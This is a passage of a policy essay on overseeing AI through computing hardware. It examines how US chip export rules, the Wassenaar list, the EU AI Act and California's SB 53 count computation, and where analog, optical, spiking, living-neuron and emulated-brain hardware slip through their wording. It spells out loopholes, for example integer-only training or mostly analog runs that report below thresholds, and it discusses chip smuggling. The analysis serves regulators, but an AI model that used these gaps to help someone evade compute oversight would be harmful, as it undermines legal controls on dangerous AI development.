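# Non-GPU computing and the limits of compute-based AI oversight

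## How AI came to be overseen through chips and computing power

Compute-based oversight means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing hardware that developers need to build and run it. "Compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation done on it, and current policy uses both meanings. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. The European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of calculation to train.

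Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through the network and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplications and additions. This computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

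Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and in practice delivers perhaps 30 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about eleven weeks, and renting them at $5.60 per chip per hour would cost a little over $100 million. Inference takes far less compute per use. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, though a service with millions of users can consume more compute over its life than the training did.

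### Why compute became the handle

People can copy data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, at almost no cost. Once a method is published, a government can do little to stop it from spreading; the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, can do only a finite amount of work, so others cannot use the capacity that one user is occupying, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it.

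Compute is a major input to AI development. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years for GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most of this work runs), so much of the rise came from spending on more chips. Developers kept spending because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data and training compute grow. Scaling laws predict average error well but are a poor guide to particular abilities. Still, they gave regulators a number, training compute, that they could estimate before a training run began and use to separate a handful of very large projects from everything else.

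The proxy is weakest for small, specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4-class models. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. The article therefore treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating it.

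### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a practical means of overseeing AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated. These observations describe the AI chips of the early 2020s, and each holds only under conditions that those chips happen to meet.

Detection works because large-scale training draws a great deal of power, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Such buildings need permits, grid connections and cooling plant, and most of them show up in satellite images. Finding a building does not reveal what runs inside it, as Sastry and colleagues concede, since most large data centres mainly do ordinary computing. Detection also works only as long as a dangerous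 amount of computation needs a conspicuous amount of electricity. A technology that cut the energy per operation a thousandfold would reduce the same cluster's demand to about 25 kilowatts, which a small workshop can draw.

Whether a developer owns chips or rents them from a cloud provider, whoever holds the chips can cut off access to them. Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, says in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that this is easier in the cloud, because a provider can end access at any time, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to reach. Denying a developer chips stops them only if nothing else can do the same work.

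Quantification may be the most fragile of these properties. Regulators can count chips, and each chip's specification lists its operations per second, memory and links to other chips. But the totals are comparable only if an operation on one machine means roughly the same as an operation on another. The unit has changed even among conventional chips, because developers have turned to numbers with fewer bits, which hardware handles faster. Sastry and colleagues refer to "operations" instead of floating-point operations for that reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Developers using a machine that calculates without discrete arithmetical steps would have no such figure to report.

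Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres. Smaller numbers denote newer and denser processes, although the label no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor, and it delivers data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. High-end AI chips are made at nodes of 7 nanometres and below, where the supply chain has severe chokepoints, or steps that few suppliers can perform. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below in 2020. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on to print the finest patterns. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design.

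This concentration of suppliers gives leverage only over hardware that needs the newest nodes. A device that performs well when made on a twenty-year-old process, or that needs no chip factory at all, does not depend on these suppliers. The concentration can also change, and by 2023 a Chinese manufacturer was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones despite the export controls.

### Factories, chips, data centres and training runs

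Oversight can act at four places between the raw wafer and the finished model. The earliest is the factories and their equipment. The American controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking machinery as well as chips, and a December 2024 package revised the rules on semiconductor production and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* sets out. Controls at this stage affect everything a factory could make, whoever designed it, but do little about machines the factory already has.

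The US measures individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,840. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of AI chips, and several engineers have proposed tamper-resistant meters inside the chip. The H100 already contains counters for its own operations, but Ansari notes that they are meant for debugging and that metering suitable for governance needs further research and development.

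The newest controls cover data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the capacity of roughly 750 H100s, to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Digitally linked sites count as one data centre.

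The last point of oversight is the training run. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of runs above a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act also sorts models by training compute. Cloud providers can support such rules because their billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari reports that software classifiers have distinguished AI training from other workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results come from cooperative settings, and the classifiers relied on signals such as power draw, network traffic and the load on accelerator cores. A machine with a different pattern of activity would need new classifiers.

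### Other digital accelerators and other kinds of computing

Some non-GPU chips hardly differ from GPUs for the purposes of oversight. These include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), wafer-scale chips (which use a whole silicon wafer as one processor), and the custom accelerators that technology companies design for their own data centres. Like GPUs, they do binary arithmetic in step with a clock, they come from the same few advanced factories, and their makers rate them in operations per second at a stated bit length. American rules already reflect this similarity. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the main chip control as applying to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", whatever their trade name. If the whole industry moved from GPUs to TPUs, Nvidia's dominance in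 design would no longer be a chokepoint, but TSMC and ASML would remain chokepoints.

Other machines compute differently. Neuromorphic chips consist of many small units that keep memory beside the logic and communicate mostly through brief signals, or spikes. Analog devices calculate with currents and other continuous quantities, optical processors do part of the calculation with light, and living-neuron computers read the responses of cultured nerve cells. In-memory computing, which calculates inside the memory array, can be digital or analog. Brain emulation is a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain, and it could run on ordinary chips. The line between these technologies and conventional computing is not sharp, since many neuromorphic chips are digital and come from ordinary factories. Any of these technologies may be hard to regulate because one or more of the conditions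 behind the four properties may not hold. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) similarly argues that audit methods were developed for static, clock-driven computation and fit spike-driven hardware poorly.

Sastry and colleagues discuss such machines in a footnote. They consider neuromorphic chips mainly useful for inference and probably still dependent on the silicon supply chain "in the short term", and they regard optical computing as mostly speculative. These judgments are a sensible basis for a rule that will soon be reviewed, but a much weaker one for a regime without an end date.

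### Oversight that has to last for decades

The most demanding use of compute oversight would be to enforce a permanent AI monopoly. A state, an alliance or a company with state backing that had the most capable AI could try to keep its lead for good by controlling compute. It would estimate how much compute a rival needed to catch up, track chips worldwide, deny large holdings to everyone else, and intervene when an unexplained concentration appeared. It would not have to watch every researcher or suppress every paper. Other people could still use AI on small machines, or on large ones that the monopolist supervised.

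Several published proposals contain parts of this, but not all of it. In the interview with Heim, the host Rob Wiblin imagines a central repository where only an extremely trusted group has custody of large numbers of chips. Heim goes further and proposes a "compute bank", a set of data centres under a new international agency, modelled on a nuclear fuel bank. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants AI developers to slow down together without the United States losing its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates the international step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei does not ask for a monopoly, but the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", in a passage that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally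 Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sastry and colleagues worry that central control of compute could entrench existing inequalities and help to suppress dissent.

A rule meant to last five years can ignore most changes in hardware. A type of machine still in the laboratory is unlikely to train a leading model within that time, and Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year anyway. Over thirty years, hardware changes matter more, even if nobody invents a new kind of computer. If the price-performance of chips keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, compute would become four to six times cheaper in five years and 4,000 to 33,000 times cheaper in thirty. GPT-4's training run would then cost about $3,000 to $26,000. The trend may well stop before then, but thirty years is also long enough for an unfamiliar technology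 to mature. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took several decades to develop, and GPUs were graphics hardware until researchers began using them for deep learning around 2010–2012.

Cheaper compute does not by itself end a monopoly, because the monopolist can buy it too. Much depends on whether safety rests on relative or absolute capability, a distinction that Sastry and colleagues draw. If safety depends on staying ahead, the actor with the most compute can keep its lead by using better hardware. If a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, more people can reach it each year on what Sastry and colleagues call "ungovernable" compute, and the lead helps only to the extent that the monopolist uses it to develop a working defence. New hardware that outsiders develop first is a threat in either case, since the monopolist may lose both its head start and its knowledge of how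 much compute they have.

Treaties and domestic safety laws both have to define what they count as computing. Ansari lists proposals for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a global "pause button" with caps on FLOP and registries of chips. The parties to any of these would have to agree on a definition, and a state that suspected its rival of working on uncounted machines would have a reason to leave. A parliament can amend its own law more easily than states can renegotiate a treaty, provided that someone notices the need. Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment and chips to centrifuges, which is a fair description of the present supply chain. The comparison is less reassuring over decades, because nuclear inspectors can work from a short list of weapons-usable materials fixed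 by physics, and nobody has a comparable list of the things that can compute.

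## What the present rules count, and which machines their wording misses

American export controls rate each chip with a formula, the EU and California count the operations in a training run, and an older international list names certain kinds of computer. These rules were written at different times and for different purposes, and their coverage of unconventional machines varies widely.

### The American chip entry of October 2022

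The US government assigns each type of export-controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2022. The original entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, excluding volatile memory, and that scored 4,800 or more for computing speed.

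The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scored 4,800, and so did one performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Paragraph a.1 covered digital processors that execute machine instructions, a.2 covered other digital units, and a.3 covered units that were "analog, multi-value, or multi-level". If a chip mixed these types, a.4 required the exporter to add up their scores. An analog signal has no bit length, so BIS had exporters multiply an analog unit's TOPS by 8, as if it worked on 8-bit numbers.

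Paragraphs a.2 and a.3 depended on the term "primitive computational unit", which BIS defined as a unit that receives one or more inputs and produces one or more outputs, with or without adjustable weights. Its examples included artificial neurons, spiking units, analog multipliers, units that compute with light, and units using memristors (components whose electrical resistance can store a value). The entry therefore covered neuromorphic, analog, in-memory and optical chips if they were fast enough.

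BIS also counted 2N − 1 operations each time such a unit updated an output from N inputs, and it counted every adjustable weight as an input. An analog unit that multiplies 256 signals by 256 weights and adds the products performs 256 multiplications and 255 additions, or 511 operations. If the weights count as inputs alongside the signals, N is 512 and the formula gives 1,023. An exporter could therefore roughly halve or double a chip's score, depending on how it interprets the rule.

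Exporters had to calculate the speed as if all the chip's processing elements were working at once. For a GPU, this gives a maximum that good software can get partway to. Most units in a spiking chip are inactive at any moment, so its official score could greatly overstate the work it actually did. For a regulator, this errs on the side of caution, but it makes the score a poor guide to what the chip can do.

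The entry covered only integrated circuits. A culture of nerve cells receives inputs, produces outputs and changes its connections with use, but it is not an integrated circuit. The companion entry for complete computers, 4A090, explicitly included analog and hybrid computers, but only if they contained a chip that exceeded the 3A090 limit.

### Why BIS had to define an operation

The 2022 rule drew 43 relevant public comments, several of them about how it measured computing power. One commenter objected that the rule measured operations per second without defining "operation", a term the industry did not define consistently. Another noted that the technical notes counted "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, which could describe almost any data processing, including what a network router does. Programmable chips posed another problem because they have no fixed calculating capacity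 until someone configures them.

The definition of bit length was also unclear. Under the 2022 notes, an operation had the bit length of its longest input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 8-bit numbers and add the products into a 32-bit running total. On a literal reading, this was a 32-bit operation, so a chip performing 600 trillion of them per second scored 19,200 instead of the 4,800 it would score at 8 bits.

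BIS accepted that the calculation was ambiguous. In Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the rule that revised the entry, it explained that it had considered a practitioner's guide, but decided that a simpler text was the better solution. The result was TPP, the measure now in use, which rests on a single kind of step, the multiply-accumulate: multiply A by B and add the result to C. The formula is:

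TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 in the TPP formula is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so the size of the running total no longer matters. Exporters add up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, they use the one that gives the highest result.

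Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800, the same as at 16 bits and more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia also advertises double the speed when half of a network's weights are zero and the chip skips them. BIS excludes the higher speed by requiring the value for "dense" matrices, where the chip skips nothing.

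BIS added a test for performance density because buyers could otherwise have assembled the same capacity from more, smaller chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now falls into the top tier of the entry if its density is at least 5.92, meaning an applicable die area of 270 square millimetres or less. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers chips of lower density.

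The applicable area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in newer process nodes. A chip made entirely on an older process therefore has an applicable area of zero, and dividing by it gives no usable result. On a literal reading, only the plain limit of 4,800 clearly applies to such a chip. This hardly matters for GPUs, which need the newer nodes, but it matters for designs that their makers hope to build on older ones.

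The same revision removed the 600-gigabyte condition from 3A090, even though BIS told one commenter that it was retaining this parameter. The removal improved oversight, since a chip no longer escapes control merely because its links to other chips are slow. A lower data-transfer test, of 150 gigabytes per second, remains in 3A991.p, an entry for less powerful chips.

### How analog units dropped out

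Both tiers of the revised entry apply to integrated circuits having "one or more digital processing units". The revision removed paragraphs a.1 to a.4, and with them the analog paragraph, the term "primitive computational unit" and the list that named spiking and photonic units.

BIS gave no reason for dropping analog units in its replies to comments on the entry or its account of the new parameters. It said it wanted to simplify the calculation, remove ambiguity and bring in more of the chips that are useful for training AI. It described the new paragraphs as an expansion of control, which they were for GPUs. The loss of analog units was probably a side effect of the simplification, though this is an inference that BIS's explanation doesn't confirm. Any maker of a digital accelerator can state its multiply-accumulate rate and bit length, whereas the 2N − 1 rule and the notional 8 bits were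 needed mainly for machines with little commercial presence.

A chip with an analog part may still fall within the entry. Analog processors usually need digital circuits to supply data and perform the steps that analog circuits handle badly. If those digital circuits count as digital processing units, the chip has "one or more" of them. The technical notes then require the exporter to aggregate TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without limiting these to digital ones. BIS could argue that the total includes the analog array's multiplications, and could take the bit length from the digital numbers fed into the array. An exporter could reply that the word "digital" applies to the whole entry and that BIS deleted a paragraph expressly covering analog units, a deletion that favours the exporter. A chip with no digital processing unit is outside the entry on any reading.

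BIS kept a note listing "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the circuits covered. The entry therefore covers digital in-memory chips if they are fast enough, along with digital accelerators such as IBM's NorthPole that keep memory beside the logic. The note less clearly covers analog in-memory chips, because a list of examples would not normally override the condition in the main text.

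Digital spiking chips have digital processing units, but their basic step need not involve multiplication. When a spike arrives, the chip adds the connection's weight to a running total. A spike is either present or absent, so there is nothing to multiply. One can still describe this synaptic operation as a multiply-accumulate in which A equals 1. Under this reading, a chip with 8-bit weights would reach a TPP of 4,800 at 300 trillion synaptic operations per second. BIS could adopt the reading in guidance without amending the entry, although makers might object that it counts multiplications their chips never perform.

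Entry 3A991.p covers chips not listed elsewhere that perform 8 TOPS or more, and its text does not include the word "digital". A fast analog chip could therefore fall under it if BIS accepted the chip's operations as multiply-accumulates. This would have little effect, because BIS controls these chips for anti-terrorism reasons, which chiefly means requiring licences for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

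### Amendments since 2023

BIS has changed 3A090 several times since then, apparently without restoring analog units. The December 2024 package put high-bandwidth memory into a new paragraph, 3A090.c, according to Squire Patton Boggs. In February 2025, a correction to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the entry again. Cleary Trade Watch still gave the "digital" wording in April 2025.

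The latest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its official summary lists new controls on data centres and chipmakers but no change to the definition of a controlled chip. However, the rule amends the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, so the wording may have changed even though the summary doesn't mention it.

Whatever the exact current wording, BIS has extended the use of the same unit, TPP, to data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the data-centre control covers the items in 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, and that its threshold is a sum of TPP. Machines without a TPP add nothing to that sum, however many a data centre holds. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed a control on the weights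 of advanced models. The government had never enforced the package containing that control, but removing the control leaves the export rules more dependent on their definition of hardware.

Under the 2026 rule, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a if the US government has not approved or authorised the chip's designer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has reduced the number of ways to overcome this presumption. A spiking or part-analog chip from an advanced factory could therefore be controlled before anyone had settled how to calculate its TPP. The presumption does not cover chips made on older processes.

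### Measures for whole computers

TPP replaced bits times TOPS, but the rules still use an older measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), for complete computers. BIS explained in 2023 that the two apply to different goods, because TPP describes a single chip and APP describes the combined performance of many. APP is expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type) and covers arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that scientific simulation needs. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so a computer that is excellent for training AI can have an unremarkable APP.

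The American definition of a supercomputer uses another measure, theoretical capacity within a given volume. It covers systems with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. BIS added that the definition does not cover computers linked over long distances through the internet. A machine that performs no floating-point arithmetic cannot meet the definition at any size. A very large machine could also fall outside it if spread over a greater volume.

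Officials chose these measures based on the computing work that worried them at the time. High-precision arithmetic mattered for simulating weapons, and low-precision multiply-accumulates became important with neural networks. In each case, regulators knew which calculations mattered and could find a rating for them on a datasheet. Neither condition is certain to hold for a new kind of machine.

### Computers listed by type

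Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Item 4.A.4 of its control list covers systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, regardless of their performance. The American list reproduces this item as ECCN 4A004.

A neural computer, in this entry, is a device designed or modified to mimic a neuron or a collection of neurons. Its hardware must be able to change the weights and number of connections among its components in response to earlier data. A GPU running a neural network does not qualify, because the weights are data in its memory and the hardware does not change. Neuromorphic chips that learn by changing their own connections come much closer to meeting the definition. Chips that only run a trained network with fixed weights probably fall outside it, even if they exchange spikes.

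Living neurons fit part of this definition better than any chip does, since their connections form, strengthen, weaken and disappear in response to past signals. But the definition refers to mimicking neurons, which real neurons do not do, and it is doubtful whether cultured tissue is a "device" with a "hardware capability". A government that wanted to control such a system could argue that the complete apparatus, including its electrodes and electronics, is a device designed to compute as neurons do. This definition supports that argument better than any other discussed here.

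4.A.4 defines an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and has logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices". This describes a machine in which light passes from one logic element to the next. Processors that multiply with light and then convert the result into an electrical signal may not qualify, depending on how much of the machine has to be "directly coupled".

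The entry's treatment of systolic arrays shows how a list of machine types can become outdated. Engineers use the term for a grid of arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours. Google's TPUs, which are among the world's most important AI chips, contain such grids. But the Wassenaar definition requires that the user be able to control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates. TPU users cannot do this, so TPUs fall outside the definition, although the entry's heading suggests they would be covered.

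Because 4.A.4 has no performance figure, it does not become obsolete as machines get faster, and nobody has to convert spikes or light into operations. But a student's demonstration has the same status under it as a machine able to train a leading model. In 2023 BIS connected the two approaches by adding a paragraph, 4A004.z, for computers of these types that also meet the performance limits in 3A090 or 4A090. Any uncertainty about the TPP of an unconventional chip therefore carries over to 4A004.z. BIS also said it would submit its new chip controls to Wassenaar for adoption.

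### Counting operations in a training run

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold for models, whatever chips they were trained on. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then has extra duties concerning systemic risk. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which it describes as numbers that computers typically represent by an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent.

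Unlike TPP, this count does not depend on bit length, so a 4-bit floating-point multiplication adds one to the total, as does a 64-bit one. Integer operations add nothing on a plain reading, so a model trained wholly with integers would have a count of zero. However, developers who train with short integers normally store a scaling factor alongside them. If that factor is a power of two, the pair matches the Act's description of a floating-point number quite closely, and the European Commission could reasonably treat it as one in guidance. It would be harder to extend the definition to a current, a pulse of light or a nerve cell.

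The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the duration of use, each chip's peak FLOP/s and the average utilisation. It can also base the estimate on the model itself. For a typical transformer, the design behind most large language models, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples. The hardware method fails for a device that has no FLOP/s rating. The model-based method still gives an estimate when an analog or optical machine trains an ordinary network, because the calculation does not depend on the machine. It is therefore the more durable method, but it would count equivalent operations, and the Act refers to actual ones. Neither method includes a conversion for a spiking network or living tissue.

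California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" and includes later fine-tuning in the total. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same phrase. Counting integer operations avoids the most obvious gap in the EU's rule and brings in digital spiking chips, whose additions are usually integer operations. But the law does not define an operation, so it leaves open some of the questions that exporters asked BIS in 2022. It also does not cover analog and optical calculation.

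Most unconventional machines would produce a partial count. If a training run required 10²⁷ operations and analog arrays performed 99 per cent of them, the remaining digital operations would number 10²⁵, which is a tenth of California's threshold and does not exceed the EU's. A developer could truthfully report that total. Regulators would find the undercount harder to spot than a missing report, because the figure would look like that of a smaller conventional model.

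The EU and California thresholds count the operations used for training, so they could miss a brain emulation even if it runs on ordinary chips. Anyone could count the emulation's operations, and the chips need export licences like any others. But a program built from a scan of a brain might involve very little training, and might not meet the definition of a general-purpose or foundation model. Running it would take a large amount of computation, which neither threshold measures.

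The EU and California can both respond to some of these gaps. The Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, without new primary legislation, and can designate models on grounds other than compute. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to enact them.

The table compares the definitions. "Covered" assumes that the machine meets any performance threshold. Only an amendment would close a "literal gap", while "open" means that a regulator could plausibly interpret the existing wording to include the machine.

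| System | 3A090, October 2022 | 3A090, October 2023 | Wassenaar 4.A.4 | EU and California training counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital spiking chip | Covered; spiking units named | Open; a synaptic operation can be read as a multiply-accumulate | Covered if the hardware alters its own connections; otherwise doubtful | California: covered. EU: open for scaled integers, literal gap for plain ones |
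| Analog chip, including analog in-memory | Covered, at a notional 8 bits | Open if it also has digital processing units; otherwise a literal gap | Literal gap, unless it is also a neural computer | Literal gap for the analog steps; digital steps count |
| Optical processor | Covered; photonic units named | Open if it also has digital processing units; otherwise a literal gap | Covered if its optical elements are directly coupled; open for hybrids | Literal gap for the steps done with light; digital steps count |
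| Living-neuron computer | Literal gap; tissue is not an integrated circuit | Literal gap | Open, with difficulty, as a neural computer | Literal gap |
| Brain emulation on ordinary chips | Chips covered, program not | Chips covered, program not | Literal gap; the entry concerns hardware | Literal gap for running it; open for any fitting to data |

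## The argument that other hardware could escape, premise by premise

Most machines that the present rules fail to count are harmless. An optical circuit on a student's bench has no TPP, but it cannot run a dangerous AI either. The worry is that some other kind of hardware could become powerful and stay out of regulators' reach. It rests on five premises:

1. Another kind of hardware can support dangerous AI capability.
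2. Someone can build it without the inputs that governments control, such as chips from the newest factories.
3. The rules do not count it.
4. Nothing else, such as its electricity use or the purchases of its builders, reveals it in time.
5. Governments cannot amend the rules in time.

If all five premises held for the same machine, its owner could lawfully reach a dangerous level of AI capability without the authorities knowing, and the official figures would show nothing unusual.

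The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If the hardware is too weak, it does not matter that nobody counts it. If it needs a controlled input, a government can stop its manufacture, whatever its official rating. If the rules count it, the owner must declare it or break the law. The owner might still hide it, but people can hide GPUs too, and a better definition of computing would not stop them. If inspectors notice the hardware early, they can investigate even if no threshold applies. And if a government can change the rules before the hardware becomes dangerous, it can close the gap before anyone exploits it.

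If the rules fail to count a machine but the other four premises are false for it, the problem is only a drafting fault. The loss of analog units from the American chip entry in 2023 looks like such a fault, at least until somebody builds an analog machine for which the other premises hold. BIS could largely fix it by restoring text it wrote in 2022.

Amendments that require new hardware take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that compute meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough. A regime that relied on such meters could therefore need up to eight years to adapt to a new kind of machine, even if its members agreed on the change immediately.

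All five premises have to hold for the same machine. It is not enough that living neurons need no chip factory and that some optical processors are fast, because these are different machines. If each premise had an even chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent. In practice the premises are linked, because officials are less likely to notice a machine that no form covers.

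### Escape from the metric, the supply chain or notice

A machine can fall outside the metric used in the rules, avoid supply-chain controls because its builders need no controlled input, or go unnoticed by the authorities. Each of these can happen without the others, even with ordinary digital chips.

A developer who trained a model entirely with plain integers on 10,000 H100s would have an EU count of zero on a literal reading. The developer would escape only the metric, because the chips would still come from the controlled supply chain and the data centre would be as conspicuous as any other.

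A country that made AI chips entirely with its own equipment would escape oversight that relies on the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls give China a stronger reason to do this, but expect it to be extremely difficult. The chips would still have a TPP, and satellites could still find the buildings that housed them.

Smuggled GPUs can escape notice. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, describes a probable case in its *Data Insights* series. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with smuggling more than $3 billion worth of chips. The rules covered the chips and the factories that made them, but the authorities appear to have lost track of where the chips went.

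The remedies differ as well. Rewording a rule can deal with an escape from its metric, but it does little about an independent supply chain, where a government has to find another point of control. Finding hidden machines requires inspection and intelligence work.

### How far earlier writers took the concern

Sastry and colleagues use "ungovernable" compute mainly to mean ordinary hardware that regulators have chosen not to regulate. They recommend exempting consumer devices and non-AI chips, because controls on everyone's computers would threaten privacy and concentrate power. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. The drawback of the exemption is that exempt hardware will gradually bring risky capabilities within reach.

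In their footnote on unfamiliar hardware, which also covers neuromorphic and optical machines, they dismiss quantum computers as probably distant and poorly suited to training AI. They add that new hardware would not remove the need for computing power. That is a good reason to expect compute to remain important, but a regulator would still need a way to measure the computing power of a machine that does no conventional arithmetic.

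In *The Looming Regulatory Gap*, an AI governance course project, Waggoner (2024) argues that more efficient GPUs, neuromorphic chips and quantum computers could make compute thresholds obsolete. The argument is mostly about efficiency. If computation becomes cheap enough, many more developers will cross a fixed threshold, even if the rules count every operation correctly.

*Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) comes closer to the problem of counting, naming photonic chips and biological organoids (small pieces of tissue grown from cells) as technologies that could make compute thresholds obsolete or hard to audit. Watson proposes a score with 13 weighted parts, in which "novel architectures and substrates" carry 7 per cent, the same as training compute. If an assessor rated each part from 0 to 10, unusual hardware could add at most 0.7 points to a total out of 10. Watson gives no performance figures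 for either technology, and the same 7 per cent covers software designs that run on ordinary GPUs. A regulator could therefore use the score to flag an unusual machine, but not to determine how powerful it was.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy assesses 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware but states that it does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. It does mention Kashif and colleagues' argument that governing neuromorphic systems is already urgent. The omission matters because Ansari treats on-chip metering of FLOP as the foundation for all threshold-based governance, and an analog array performs no floating-point operations for such a meter to count.

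These works mostly back up the premise about counting. None of them shows that a particular unconventional machine could support dangerous capability, or that anyone could build one without controlled inputs.

### Three routes to dangerous capability

How powerful the hardware must be depends on where the AI comes from. The owner of an unconventional machine could train a model on it, run a model that someone else trained on GPUs, or, in principle, obtain a mind without training by emulating a brain.

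Training demands the most of hardware, because the machine must compute how each weight contributed to the errors and make small, accurate changes many times. Brain emulation might avoid this, but it would require a detailed scan of a brain and a machine large enough to run the emulation.

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, the fragment of text that a language model produces in one step. Each active weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so each token requires about 44 billion operations. At 50 tokens a second, faster than most people read, the model performs 2.2 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of one per cent of an H100's peak. Epoch AI estimates that training the July 2025 version took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A single copy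 producing text at that speed would take nearly 70,000 years to perform that many.

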